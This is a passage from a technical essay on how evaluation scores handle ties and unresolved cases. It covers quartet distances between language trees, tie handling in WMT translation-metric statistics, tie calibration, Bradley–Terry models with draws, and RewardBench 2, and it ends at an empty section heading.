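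A fair baseline also has to account for any information the program was given. Snir and colleagues studied trees in which the positions of some leaves are fixed and the rest are random. With half of the leaves fixed, the average quartet distance between two such trees can be as low as 0.21, and in the least favourable arrangement it is between 0.57 and 0.61. If a linguist gives a program half of the tree, a distance of 0.2 may be no better than chance, so the evaluator should randomize only the part the program had to work out.

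### Later uses, and a change in the formula

The GQD became a common way to test language trees. *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources* used it to compare tree-building methods on Glottolog's families and on random samples of languages.

In *Are Automatic Methods for Cognate Detection Good Enough for Phylogenetic Reconstruction*, Rama, List and colleagues (2018) used the GQD to test whether a program can replace the linguists who mark which words share an ancestor. They built trees for five language families from the linguists' judgments and from six automatic methods, then compared them with Glottolog's trees. The linguists' judgments gave better trees in four families, but the GQD of the best automatic method was at most 0.015 higher. In Austronesian, the best automatic method had a GQD of 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the linguists' judgments. These results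 somewhat favor the automatic methods, because the best of the six was chosen after the results were known. Still, the GQD works best for comparisons like this, because all the methods within a family are compared with the same reference tree, which has the same unresolved parts for each. This also applies to the study by Häuser and colleagues, who found that trees built from all the available synonyms had an average distance of 0.22 from Glottolog's trees. When they picked one synonym at random for each meaning, the typical distance was 0.25.

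An alternative is to improve the reference instead of the score. *How Accurate and Robust Are the Phylogenetic Estimates of Austronesian Language Relationships?* compared 4,200 trees from an earlier analysis with Ethnologue's classification and found a mean quartet distance of 0.223. Because that classification is highly unresolved, the researchers built a second reference by taking a summary of their own trees and moving 25 languages to the places that the linguistic evidence supports. The distance fell to 0.085. Some of that improvement was inevitable, since the new reference came from the trees they were testing.

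Chang, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Sound Change Prediction for Phylogenetic Inference*, use the name GQD for a slightly different formula. They take the butterflies in the expert tree, subtract those that the inferred tree shares, and divide by the butterflies in the expert tree:

(D + R₁) / (C + D + R₁).

The extra R₁ penalizes a program for every quartet that the experts resolved and it did not. In the five-leaf example, the star now scores 1 instead of 0, while the refinement still scores 0 and the tree that separates a from b still scores 2/3.

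If the inferred tree is binary, R₁ is zero and the two formulas give the same result. They can differ when the inferred tree also has polytomies. This was possible in the study by Chang and colleagues, because they merged equally good trees into a consensus tree, which can leave branches unsplit where the trees conflict. On 21 Tukanoan languages of South America, the best of their ten runs scored 0.12, and the average was 0.295. The reference tree was partly built with the method they were automating, so the score measures how well they reproduced the expert version of that method more than how close they came to the true history.

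The later formula is better for most purposes. It still doesn't penalize a tree for resolving groupings that the experts left open, and it no longer gives a tree a better score for leaving groupings unresolved when the experts resolved them.

### A fixed price for each gap

If the score doesn't penalize programs for resolving splits that the expert tree leaves unresolved, a program that resolves the Dravidian split at random scores the same as one that resolves it correctly. If the polytomy is hard, both programs are wrong to resolve it, but neither loses points.

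The *parametric distance* of Bansal and colleagues puts a price p, between 0 and 1, on each quartet that one tree resolves and the other does not:

d = D + p(R₁ + R₂).

At p = 0, only contradictions count, as in the GQD. At p = 1, resolving an open quartet counts as much as contradicting a settled one, and dividing by the total number of quartets gives the standard quartet distance. Bansal and colleagues describe p = 0 as the soft view of a polytomy and p = 1 as the hard view. An evaluator who is unsure can choose a value in between. For rooted trees, the same formula works with *triplets*, sets of three leaves, which also have three possible resolutions because any leaf can be the outsider.

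All four quartet scores put prices on the same three kinds of difference.

| Score | Contradiction (D) | Only the expert tree resolves it (R₁) | Only the inferred tree resolves it (R₂) | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartet distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | all quartets |
| GQD, original | 1 | 0 | 0 | expert butterflies |
| GQD, later formula | 1 | 1 | 0 | expert butterflies |
| Parametric distance | 1 | p | p | nothing |

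The choice of penalty does not affect the programs' ranking if every program returns a binary tree. R₁ is then zero and R₂ is the number of stars in the expert tree, so every program receives the same total penalty for the stars. In this case, the standard quartet distance is the GQD on a compressed scale. If the experts resolve 60 percent of the quartets, this distance equals 0.4 + 0.6 × GQD.

The two views therefore disagree about rankings only when some programs leave branches unsplit. They also disagree about comparisons between references with different numbers of unresolved branches, where any positive penalty makes the programs look worse on the coarser reference.

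### The same distance for rankings

Bansal and colleagues took the idea from work on rankings with ties. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* explains that this work was needed because sorting a database catalogue by a field with only a few distinct values produces many ties, and there were no sound mathematical principles for comparing the resulting lists.

*Partial rankings* (2018) gives the definition by the computer scientist Ronald Fagin and his colleagues, which extends Kendall's tau, a standard way of comparing rankings by counting pairs. It has the same form, D + p(R₁ + R₂), but D is the number of pairs that the two rankings order in opposite ways, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of pairs that only one of them orders.

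In the earlier example of four translations, one pair is discordant and two pairs are tied only by the translator, so the distance is 1 + 2p. The distance is 1 if p = 0, 2 if p = 1/2, and 3 if p = 1.

### Why the price should be at least one half

A distance is a *metric* if it is never negative, is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical objects, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. The parametric distance satisfies the triangle inequality only if p is at least 1/2.

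Three rooted trees with leaves a, b and c show this. The first groups a with b, the second joins all three leaves at one point, and the third groups a with c. The first and third contradict each other, so the distance between them is 1. Each is at a distance p, the penalty, from the unresolved second tree. The triangle inequality requires p + p ≥ 1, so any penalty below one half violates it. For example, with a penalty of 0.3, the distances through the unresolved tree add up to 0.6, which is less than the direct distance of 1.

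A penalty p of at least one half is also sufficient for the triangle inequality. The distance between two trees is the sum of their distances over all triplets, so we only need to check three leaves at a time. If the middle tree agrees with one of the outer trees on those leaves, the distance through the middle tree equals the direct distance. Otherwise, each of the two steps is at least p, so their sum is at least 2p and therefore at least 1. The direct distance is at most 1, so the inequality holds. The same proof works for quartets and for pairs in a ranking.

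At p = 0, the problem is worse because different trees can have a distance of zero. For p between 0 and 1/2, the triangle inequality fails only to a limited extent. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) had already studied measures that are "almost" metrics. These measures obey a relaxed version of the inequality and stay within fixed multiples of a true metric, and the paper proves that these two properties are equivalent. The parametric distance is one of these measures for every p above 0.

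An evaluator who scores one program against one reference doesn't need a metric. Pompei and colleagues point out that their generalized scores are neither metrics nor symmetric, which suits their purpose because the expert tree and the inferred tree have different roles. A metric becomes useful when an evaluator wants to combine several expert trees. The natural choice is the *median tree*, the one with the smallest total distance to all of them, but it may be very hard to find. If the distance is a metric, the expert tree closest overall to the others is a simple substitute, because its total distance is at most twice the median's. If the penalty for being unresolved is zero, searching for a median is pointless, because a star is at distance zero from every tree and so is always a perfect median.

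### Why two thirds is a natural price

Suppose that three experts each submit a fully resolved tree for a, b and c, and that each picks a different outsider. A consensus tree that matches one expert's tree contradicts the other two, for a total distance of 2. An unresolved consensus tree contradicts none of them but is at distance p from each, for a total of 3p. The unresolved tree therefore has the smaller total distance when p is below 2/3.

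Bansal and colleagues prove that this threshold holds for trees of any size. If every input tree is fully resolved and p is at least 2/3, there is always a fully resolved median tree. Their proof starts with a consensus that still has a polytomy and shows that it can be split without increasing the total distance. Each expert tree resolves each open triplet in one of three ways, so some way of splitting the polytomy must agree with the expert trees at least once for every two disagreements. Each agreement reduces the total distance by p, and each disagreement adds 1 − p. At p = 2/3, one agreement removes 2/3 and two disagreements add 2/3, so the total distance does not increase, and the step can be repeated until no polytomies remain.

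Rankings differ from trees because a pair has only two possible orders. If two experts order a pair in opposite ways, a tie has a total distance of 2p from the two experts, and either order has a total distance of 1. The tie is better only if p is below 1/2, where the distance is no longer a metric. For trees, if p is between 1/2 and 2/3, the distance is a metric and the consensus can still leave a question open when the experts are evenly divided.

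Suppose that a quartet the expert tree leaves unresolved has a true resolution, and that the three possibilities are equally likely. Whichever one a program picks, it will be wrong with probability 2/3. A penalty of 2/3 is therefore the expected error against a random resolution of the expert tree. For a tied pair, the corresponding penalty is 1/2.

The five-leaf example confirms this. The expert tree has three full resolutions, which join d with e, c with e, or c with d. The refinement ((a,b),c,(d,e)) matches the first and differs from each of the others on two quartets, so its average distance is (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3. This equals two open quartets at 2/3 each. The tree ((a,c),b,(d,e)) has distances of 2, 4 and 4, which average 10/3, or two contradictions plus the same 4/3.

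The penalty for a program's answer to an open question should be the probability that the answer is wrong. If the polytomy is certainly hard, every resolution is wrong and the penalty should be 1. If it is soft and the program has no relevant information, the penalty should be 2/3. Any lower penalty assumes that the program does better than guessing, and a penalty of zero assumes that it is always right. A lower penalty may be fair to a program with more data than the experts had, but an evaluator cannot tell from the expert tree alone.

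The parametric distance is crude for the same reason, because it applies the same penalty to every gap. A program that works from existing data is more likely to place Adamawa Fali, for which only the analysis is unfinished, than Sawi, for which the key data are missing.

### The Hausdorff distance

An evaluator can avoid setting a penalty for unresolved parts of a tree by treating the tree as the set of all fully resolved trees consistent with it. The *Hausdorff distance* compares two such sets. To compute it, the evaluator finds the distance from each tree in either set to the closest tree in the other set, then takes the largest of these distances. If the Hausdorff distance is 4, every resolution of either tree differs from some resolution of the other by at most 4 quartets.

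For rankings with ties, there is a simple formula, D + max(R₁, R₂). It gives 1 + 2 = 3 for the four translations.

No such formula is known for trees. Bansal and colleagues could show only that the Hausdorff distance is at least D plus two thirds of the larger of R₁ and R₂, and at most D + R₁ + R₂ + U. Ties in one ranking can always be broken to contradict the other ranking on every tied pair that it orders, but for trees the researchers could guarantee this for only two thirds of the corresponding quartets. Quartets that are unresolved in both trees are also a problem, because they can't always be resolved the same way in both.

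In the five-leaf example, the Hausdorff distance between the star and the expert tree is 4, but the formula for rankings would give 3 because the expert tree resolves three quartets that the star does not. The formula gives too low a value because one resolution of the star, which joins a with c and b with d, differs from every resolution of the expert tree on at least four quartets.

| Inferred tree | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 1 | Hausdorff |
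|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ((a,b),c,(d,e)) | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| ((a,c),b,(d,e)) | 2 | 3 | 3.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Star | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each number is a count of quartets, out of five. With any penalty above zero, the refinement comes first, the star second and the tree that breaks up the experts' pair last. The Hausdorff distance ties the star with the last tree because it scores an unresolved tree by its worst possible resolution. This is too harsh on a program that leaves uncertain groupings unresolved, so the Hausdorff distance is a poor choice for scoring, but it is useful for finding how far apart two incomplete trees could be once resolved.

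### The cost of computing each distance

The Robinson-Foulds distance requires few comparisons because a tree with n leaves has at most n − 3 internal branches. The number of quartets grows much faster. The 974 languages in Jäger's study form about 37 billion quartets, and the 3,399 varieties in Wientzek's form about 5.6 trillion. Doubling the number of languages makes checking the quartets one by one take 16 times as long.

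Faster algorithms count quartets in bulk, but polytomies make this difficult. For two binary trees, the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of leaves. Dudek and Gawrychowski (2018), in *Computing Quartet Distance is Equivalent to Counting 4-Cycles*, found a method for trees with polytomies of any size whose running time grows roughly as n^1.48. Doubling the number of leaves therefore multiplies the time by about 2.8, compared with slightly more than 4 for the previous general method. They also showed that matching the speed for binary trees would require a surprisingly fast way to count closed loops of four links in a network, a problem that computer scientists have studied for decades. Triplets in rooted trees are easier to count, and a fast algorithm exists even for trees with polytomies.

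Bansal and colleagues give a method for computing the parametric distance on triplets in time that grows with the square of the number of leaves. Their method for quartets is equally fast, but it is exact only at p = 1/2 and otherwise correct to within a factor of two. They know of no efficient way to compute the Hausdorff distance between trees and suspect that none exists.

Once a program has counted D, R₁ and R₂, it can calculate the distance for any value of p with one multiplication and one addition. An evaluator who is unsure whether a polytomy is hard or soft can therefore report the distance for several values of p.

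## Giving credit for predicting ties

It seemed unfair to penalize a program for splitting languages that the experts left unsplit, because the experts usually lacked the evidence to decide. Expert translators, however, have the source text and both translations in front of them, so if they find no errors in either, their equal scores are a judgment that the translations are equally good. On this view, a metric that ranks one of the two higher has made a mistake, and a metric that rates them equal deserves credit.

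The argument gets stronger as translation improves. Deutsch and colleagues expect ties to become more common because better systems produce more translations without errors. In their 2022 data, experts tied 53 percent of the English–German pairs, 44 percent of the English–Russian pairs and 42 percent of the Chinese–English pairs, so a statistic that ignores ties discards nearly half of the expert judgments.

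### How Kendall's tau treats ties

*Meta-evaluation* tests how well an automatic metric agrees with human ratings. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest for metrics, which it judged for years with versions of Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. It is 1 if the metric orders every pair as the human did and −1 if it reverses every pair. The versions differ mainly in how they handle ties.

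| Version | Formula | Years at WMT | Pairs tied only by the human | Pairs tied only by the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_a | (C − D) / all pairs | none | pull the score towards 0 | pull the score towards 0 |
| τ_b | (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)) | 2021–2022 | pull the score towards 0 | pull the score towards 0 |
| τ₁₀ | (C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | ignored | as bad as a contradiction |
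| τ₁₃ | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 | ignored | ignored |
| τ₁₄ | (C − D) / (C + D + T_m) | 2014–2016 | ignored | half as bad as a contradiction |

None of these versions rewards a metric for matching a human tie. Four of them ignore pairs that are tied in both the metric and human scores, and τ_a lowers the metric's score for such pairs.

In 2010, WMT's organizers left out human ties because they did not want to penalize a metric for a small difference between two translations that the human had rated equal. Later, when crowd workers supplied the scores, the organizers kept only pairs with a large difference in human score, because they did not trust small differences. WMT began using expert translators' error markings in 2020, but its statistics continued to give no credit for correctly predicted ties for two more years.

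### Counting a correct tie as a correct answer

Deutsch and colleagues proposed treating each pair as a question with three possible answers: the first translation is better, the second is better, or they are equal. The metric's score is the share of pairs that it gets right:

accuracy with ties = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm).

This is the ranking counterpart of one minus the standard quartet distance, which also gives full credit to a system that leaves unresolved exactly what the experts left unresolved.

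Their example has six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric A gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only mistake is to swap the last two. Metric B gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It correctly orders all nine pairs that the human ranked, but it also ranks the six pairs that the human tied.

| Metric | τ_a | τ_b | τ₁₀, τ₁₃ and τ₁₄ | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
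| A | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Metric A gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and Metric B gets 9. Yet τ_b gives them nearly the same score, and the other versions of tau score Metric B higher. Three of those versions give Metric B a perfect score, the same as they would give a metric that copied the human scores exactly.

### Gaining by making hard cases undefined

The older statistics also had a loophole. WMT usually calculates τ separately for each source sentence, using its 15 or so translations, and then averages the results. If a metric gives all of them the same score, calculating τ_b requires dividing by zero, so in practice the software leaves that sentence out of the average.

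A metric can therefore raise its average τ_b by giving the same score to all translations of a sentence when it would otherwise rank them poorly. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this with Metric-X, one of the two best metrics in the 2022 contest. They divided its range of scores into a few equal intervals and replaced each score with the number of its interval. Close scores often became ties, so more sentences dropped out of the average, which rose by a large margin even though the change had only removed information from the scores.

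The loophole also affected the real contest, although there is no sign that anyone exploited it. MaTESe, a metric that marks errors and adds up their weights, had a τ_b of 0.281 on English–German, ahead of Metric-X at 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X was ahead with 0.296.

Setting the undefined values to zero would close the loophole but penalize a metric for tying 15 translations that the experts also tied. Accuracy with ties avoids the problem because it always has a value.

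### Tie calibration

Accuracy with ties penalizes metrics that produce long decimal numbers, because they almost never give two translations exactly the same score. Metric-X tied only 0.7 percent of the English–German pairs. Its accuracy was 0.325, while a dummy metric that gave every translation the same score reached 0.534 and came fourth out of 18.

Deutsch and colleagues' solution is *tie calibration*, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold, ε. A program finds the best threshold for each metric as follows:

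1. Calculate the difference between the metric's scores for each pair of translations, and sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
2. Calculate the accuracy with ε at zero.
3. Raise ε to the next difference in the list, turn that pair into a tie, and update the accuracy.
4. Continue to the end of the list, then keep the ε that gave the highest accuracy.

Suppose that a translator rates P, Q and R equal and S worse, and that a metric scores them 0.91, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.80.

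| ε | Pair that becomes a tie | Translator's judgment | Correct pairs out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 3 |
| 0.01 | P, Q | equal | 4 |
| 0.04 | R, S | R better | 3 |
| 0.06 | Q, R | equal | 4 |
| 0.07 | P, R | equal | 5 |
| 0.10 | Q, S | Q better | 4 |
| 0.11 | P, S | P better | 3 |

The best threshold, 0.07, recovers all three of the translator's ties but loses one correct ranking, R over S. It also makes P equal to R and R equal to S, while P is still better than S. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency, which arises because the threshold applies to pairs and does not produce an overall ranking.

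Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a metric's correct predictions are ties or rankings, so they also suggest separate figures for each. In the example, the calibrated metric predicts four ties, three of them correctly (a precision of 75 percent), and finds all three of the translator's ties (a recall of 100 percent). It ranks the other two pairs correctly but misses the translator's third ranking. For COMET-22, another leading metric, a score combining precision and recall was much higher for ties than for rankings at almost every threshold.

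With calibration, the results for English–German changed considerably. The table gives each metric's rank among 18 in brackets.

| Metric | Pairs it ties before calibration | τ_b | τ₁₀ | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
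| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| Same score for everything | 100% | 0 (17) | −1 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4, which gets its scores by prompting the language model GPT-4, came first, fifteenth or sixth depending on the statistic. Its τ₁₀ is low because τ₁₀ counts a tie as a contradiction whenever the human ranked the pair. Breaking these ties by coin flip would turn about half of them into correct rankings. For MaTESe, this raises τ₁₀ from −0.459 to about 0.15, so adding random noise to a metric's scores can improve its τ₁₀.

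### Objections to calibration

The most common objection is that calibration chooses the threshold on the test set, using the human scores that the metric is supposed to predict. Deutsch and colleagues checked how much this matters by swapping thresholds between the 2021 and 2022 data for one metric, BLEURT-20. For English–German, accuracy changed by about 2 percent of its value. For Chinese–English, the threshold did not transfer. They suspect this was because the experts gave tied scores to only 23 percent of pairs in 2021, compared with 41 percent in 2022, so predicting a tie almost never helped in the earlier data.

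They reply that the comparison between metrics is fair because every metric gets the same advantage. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use a metric on new translations. A high calibrated accuracy shows that some threshold would have worked, but the user still has to find one without human scores.

Calibration also can't help a metric that ties too often, because it adds ties but never breaks them. This matters when human ties are rare. When Deutsch and colleagues compared all the English–Russian translations with each other, including translations of different sentences, only 22 percent of the pairs were human ties. MaTESe came fifteenth out of 17 on calibrated accuracy, although it had the highest τ₁₃, which counts only pairs that neither the humans nor the metric tied. Some of that penalty is fair, since a metric that can't tell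 a good translation from a bad one is less useful, but some of it may only reflect a coarse scoring scale.

Another problem is that calibrated accuracy has a high floor. A large enough threshold ties everything, so a metric can always do as well as the dummy. REUSE's rankings tended to be the opposite of the experts', yet it still scored 0.534, the same as the dummy. English–German scores therefore ranged only from 0.534 to 0.605, and an evaluator who sees only a score of 0.534 could easily mistake it for moderate skill.

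The number of human ties also depends partly on how the scores are calculated. Google's scoring method adds up the weights of the errors in a translation, while a method from the company Unbabel also divides by the translation's length. Switching to Unbabel's method cut the share of tied English–Russian pairs from 44 to 37 percent, although the experts had marked the same errors. Only ties between error-free translations are certain to remain after the switch.

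### Programs that see only part of the input

A *sentinel metric* is a program deliberately built without access to information it needs to score translations properly. One sentinel scores a translation without the source text, so it can detect clumsy writing but can't check the meaning. Another uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. If a sentinel ranks high, something may be wrong with the data or the statistic.

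In the 2024 contest, the sentinel that saw only the translation ranked sixth out of 26 metrics on calibrated accuracy for English–German. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the next year's average results for 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The same sentinel scored 0.494 on individual passages, ahead of all 12 general-purpose language models that the organizers used as *judges*, or models that rate other models' outputs. The best judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.489. It narrowly beat the sentinel on the two remaining language pairs, with 0.496 against 0.492.

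GPT-4.1 was also the most accurate entry at telling which translation system was better overall, a task on which the sentinel did badly. It would be odd if it were really worse at judging single passages than a program that can't see the source. Ties may partly explain its lower score there. Most of the 2025 human scores came from a 0-to-100 slider, on which exact ties are less likely than with error counts. The source-only sentinel, which ties every pair, scored 0.193, which implies that humans tied about 19 percent of the pairs. If the language models often gave several translations the same round number, calibration could not have separated them. Lavie and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they also mention the harder and longer texts and the wider range of languages as possible causes of the unusual results.

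A high-ranking sentinel doesn't always mean that the statistic is at fault. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain that the human ranking of translation systems mostly follows whichever quality varies more among them: *adequacy*, which means conveying the source's meaning, or *fluency*, which means reading naturally. They measure the balance as

β = variance in adequacy / (variance in adequacy + variance in fluency),

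and they reweight the systems to reach whatever balance the evaluator wants. If β is low, the systems differ mainly in fluency, and a program that sees only the translation should agree with the human ranking fairly well. Their analysis concerns whole systems, but the same reasoning applies to single passages. An evaluator should therefore check β before blaming the statistic for a sentinel's success.

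### Weighting differences by their size

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) does blame the statistic. It criticizes accuracy with ties, which Deutsch had helped to design, for ignoring how large a difference is. If one translation has no errors and another has a misplaced comma, the experts' scores differ slightly, and a metric that calls the translations equal gets no credit, just as if it had called a good translation and gibberish equal.

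Their alternative is *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP). For every two translations of the same source, it takes the difference between the human scores, Δh, and between the metric's scores, Δm. It then calculates a single Pearson correlation, a standard measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, over the differences from the whole data set. Because each pair enters once in each direction, the average difference is zero, and the formula reduces to

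PDP = Σ(Δh × Δm) / √(Σ Δh² × Σ Δm²).

If the human tied a pair, Δh is zero, so the pair adds nothing to the numerator. The metric's difference still adds its square to the denominator, which lowers a positive score. A difference of 0.1 adds a hundredth as much as a difference of 1. PDP therefore needs no threshold, because tiny differences between translations the human tied barely change the score.

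On English–German data from 2024, PDP moved the translation-only sentinel from sixth to sixteenth place. Dilanni and Deutsch also used data from 2023 in which experts had scored the same translations in two further rounds. If human experts are better judges than metrics, the new human scores should rank highest when entered as if they were metrics. PDP ranked them first and second for English–German, while calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. This test assumes the experts are better, but some metrics may now be better than individual human raters.

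Dilanni and Deutsch also built an artificial metric for each type of error, which detected that type perfectly and nothing else. The experts marked 1,884 punctuation errors, with an average weight of 0.14. They also marked 39 cases in which the output was not a translation at all, each with a weight of 25.

| Artificial metric | Total weight of its errors | Calibrated accuracy (rank of 23) | PDP (rank of 23) |
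|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation only | 262 | 0.526 (3) | 0.038 (15) |
| Non-translations only | 975 | 0.431 (16) | 0.459 (2) |

A metric that found no errors would have scored 0.429 on calibrated accuracy, so finding every non-translation added almost nothing to the score. Across all the error types, PDP correlated more strongly with the average weight of an error, with a rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.30 for calibrated accuracy. Calibrated accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of errors, at 0.66 against 0.40 for PDP. Both correlated about equally well with the total weight.

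A single extreme score can distort PDP, although capping the scores can limit the distortion. On English–Spanish, PDP moved the sentinel up from tenth place to seventh. Dilanni and Deutsch consider that result less reliable because so many translations had perfect human scores. Calibrated accuracy barely distinguished the metrics on this data, with all 26 scoring between 0.680 and 0.689.

PDP also doesn't reward ties the way Deutsch and colleagues originally wanted. On the six translations in their example, Metric B, which ranked every pair, does better than Metric A, with a PDP of 0.83 against 0.71. Accuracy with ties suits a user who needs to know when two translations are equally good, while PDP suits one who mainly wants to avoid serious mistakes.

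### What the translation contests use now

The 2025 contest kept calibrated accuracy for individual passages. For whole systems, it used *soft pairwise accuracy*, which extends the idea of a tie to degrees of confidence. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a value p_H between 0 and 1 for how clearly one system beats the other, with values near 0.5 meaning that the data do not separate them. The same test on the metric's scores gives p_m. The metric's result is then

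1 − the average of |p_H − p_m| over all pairs of systems.

If the human scores give 0.50 and the metric gives 0.45, the metric loses 0.05 on that pair. If the metric gives 0.02, it loses 0.48, because 0.02 indicates near certainty about a pair that the human scores don't settle. When Lavie and colleagues compared this measure with ordinary pairwise accuracy, the two gave nearly the same scores, but the soft version separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

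IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar contest for spoken language, uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems but still uses the older τ_b for individual segments.

WMT (2026) said it would compare metrics with human scores for both passages and systems in its score-prediction task, but the task description did not name the statistics. WMT also changed how the human scores are collected. Under the new procedure, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators see several translations of the same text together. They mark the errors and then choose a score in steps of five points, with a description for each range. Fewer possible scores should produce more exact ties, and seeing the translations side by side makes it more plausible that equal scores are deliberate.

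Another new task directly addresses error-free translations, which produce most ties and the most trustworthy ones. WMT (2026) asked programs to detect passages without errors, meaning those with a human score of at least 85 and no marked errors. A program that can do this will identify two flawless translations as equal.

The organizers chose the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which counts true and false positives (TP and FP) and true and false negatives (TN and FN):

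MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The formula is undefined for a program that gives the same answer every time, so evaluators normally set the score to zero. Such a program therefore can't benefit from a lopsided data set the way the dummy metric does under calibrated accuracy. One of the contest's baselines is a program of this kind that labels every passage as containing errors.

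Teams that entered a scoring metric also had to submit their own threshold before seeing the human scores. This tests whether they can choose a good threshold in advance, a skill that tie calibration takes for granted. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes how one team prepared. The team had little data from the new annotation procedure and could not assume that the best threshold for 2025 would still be best, so they adjusted their prompts until small changes in the threshold barely affected the score, even if this meant giving up the highest score on the old data.

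### Paired comparisons with ties

People often compare language models by asking which of two answers is better instead of scoring each one. The *Bradley–Terry model* is the standard way to turn these comparisons into a ranking. It gives each language model i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). This formula doesn't allow ties, but statisticians found ways to include them long before language models existed.

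Rao and Kupper (1967), in *Ties in Paired-Comparison Experiments*, added a number θ, which is at least 1:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + θπⱼ),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)πᵢπⱼ / ((πᵢ + θπⱼ)(θπᵢ + πⱼ)).

The idea is close to tie calibration. Suppose a rater perceives the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths with random noise, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than ln θ. This produces exactly these formulas, with ln θ corresponding to ε. If θ is 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

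Davidson (1970), in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments*, used a different number, ν, which is at least 0:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

With θ = 2 or ν = 1, two equally strong models each win, lose and draw a third of the time. If one is four times as strong as the other, Davidson's model gives it 57 percent wins, 29 percent draws and 14 percent losses. Rao and Kupper's model gives 67, 22 and 11 percent. Under both formulas, draws are most likely between equals, so a draw is evidence that two models are close in strength.

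Davidson's model also justifies the chess rule that a draw counts as exactly half a win for each side. When we multiply the probabilities of all the results together, each win contributes a factor of πᵢ to the numerator, and each draw contributes √πᵢ√πⱼ.

### Draws on arena leaderboards

On an *arena* leaderboard, users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. Leaderboards have usually treated a draw as half a win. Under the Elo system from chess, a model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64. If they draw, the higher-rated model scores only 0.5, so it loses points and its opponent gains the same number, about 4.5 with a typical step size of 32.

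This makes sense if a draw shows that the models are about equally good. But if a user asks for the capital of France, two models of very different ability will both answer correctly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that draws often reveal more about the question than about the models. In three sets of arena data, they left the ratings unchanged after each draw and tested how well the ratings predicted the results of battles, including draws. Accuracy improved by a relative 1 to 3 percent for all four rating systems. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones.

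The improvement is small, so counting draws as half a win does little harm on average. Dropping draws may also discard good evidence that two models are equal, such as a draw on a hard question. It might be better to let ν in Davidson's model vary with the question, so that draws are expected on easy questions and change the ratings less.

Easy questions are useful for testing a judge. If two models both answer "Paris", the tie gives little evidence of which model is stronger, but a judge that strongly prefers one of the answers has made a mistake. Similarly, in translation, a simple sentence that every system translates perfectly doesn't help rank the systems, but it can reveal a metric that scores equally good translations differently.

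### Testing reward models on equally good answers

A *reward model* is a program that scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. If the reward model scores one correct answer higher than another for no good reason, training may teach the language model the same arbitrary preference. A test that only pairs good answers with bad ones would not detect this.

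*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a set of questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose a reward model gives red 2.1, green 2.0 and blue 1.6, and its highest score for a wrong answer is 1.3. The model meets the first requirement, since even blue scores higher than any wrong answer. But it fails the second, because the 0.5 gap between red and blue is larger than the 0.3 gap between blue and the highest-scoring wrong answer.

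This test needs no ε, because the reward model's own gap between right and wrong answers sets the scale. A model that gives everything the same score also fails, since it never scores the correct answers above the wrong ones. The ties are easy to defend because the questions are simple. The same test is harder to justify for two long answers that an expert rated equal after finding different faults in each, since another expert might reasonably have preferred one of them.

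## Scoring against the range of answers experts give

A tie from one expert shows only that this expert had no preference. If several experts judge the same item, the evaluator can see how much they differ and need not reduce their answers to one. The evaluator can then use a soft label, the share of experts who gave each answer, as the reference and score the model on how closely its probabilities match those shares.

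### The case for keeping disagreement

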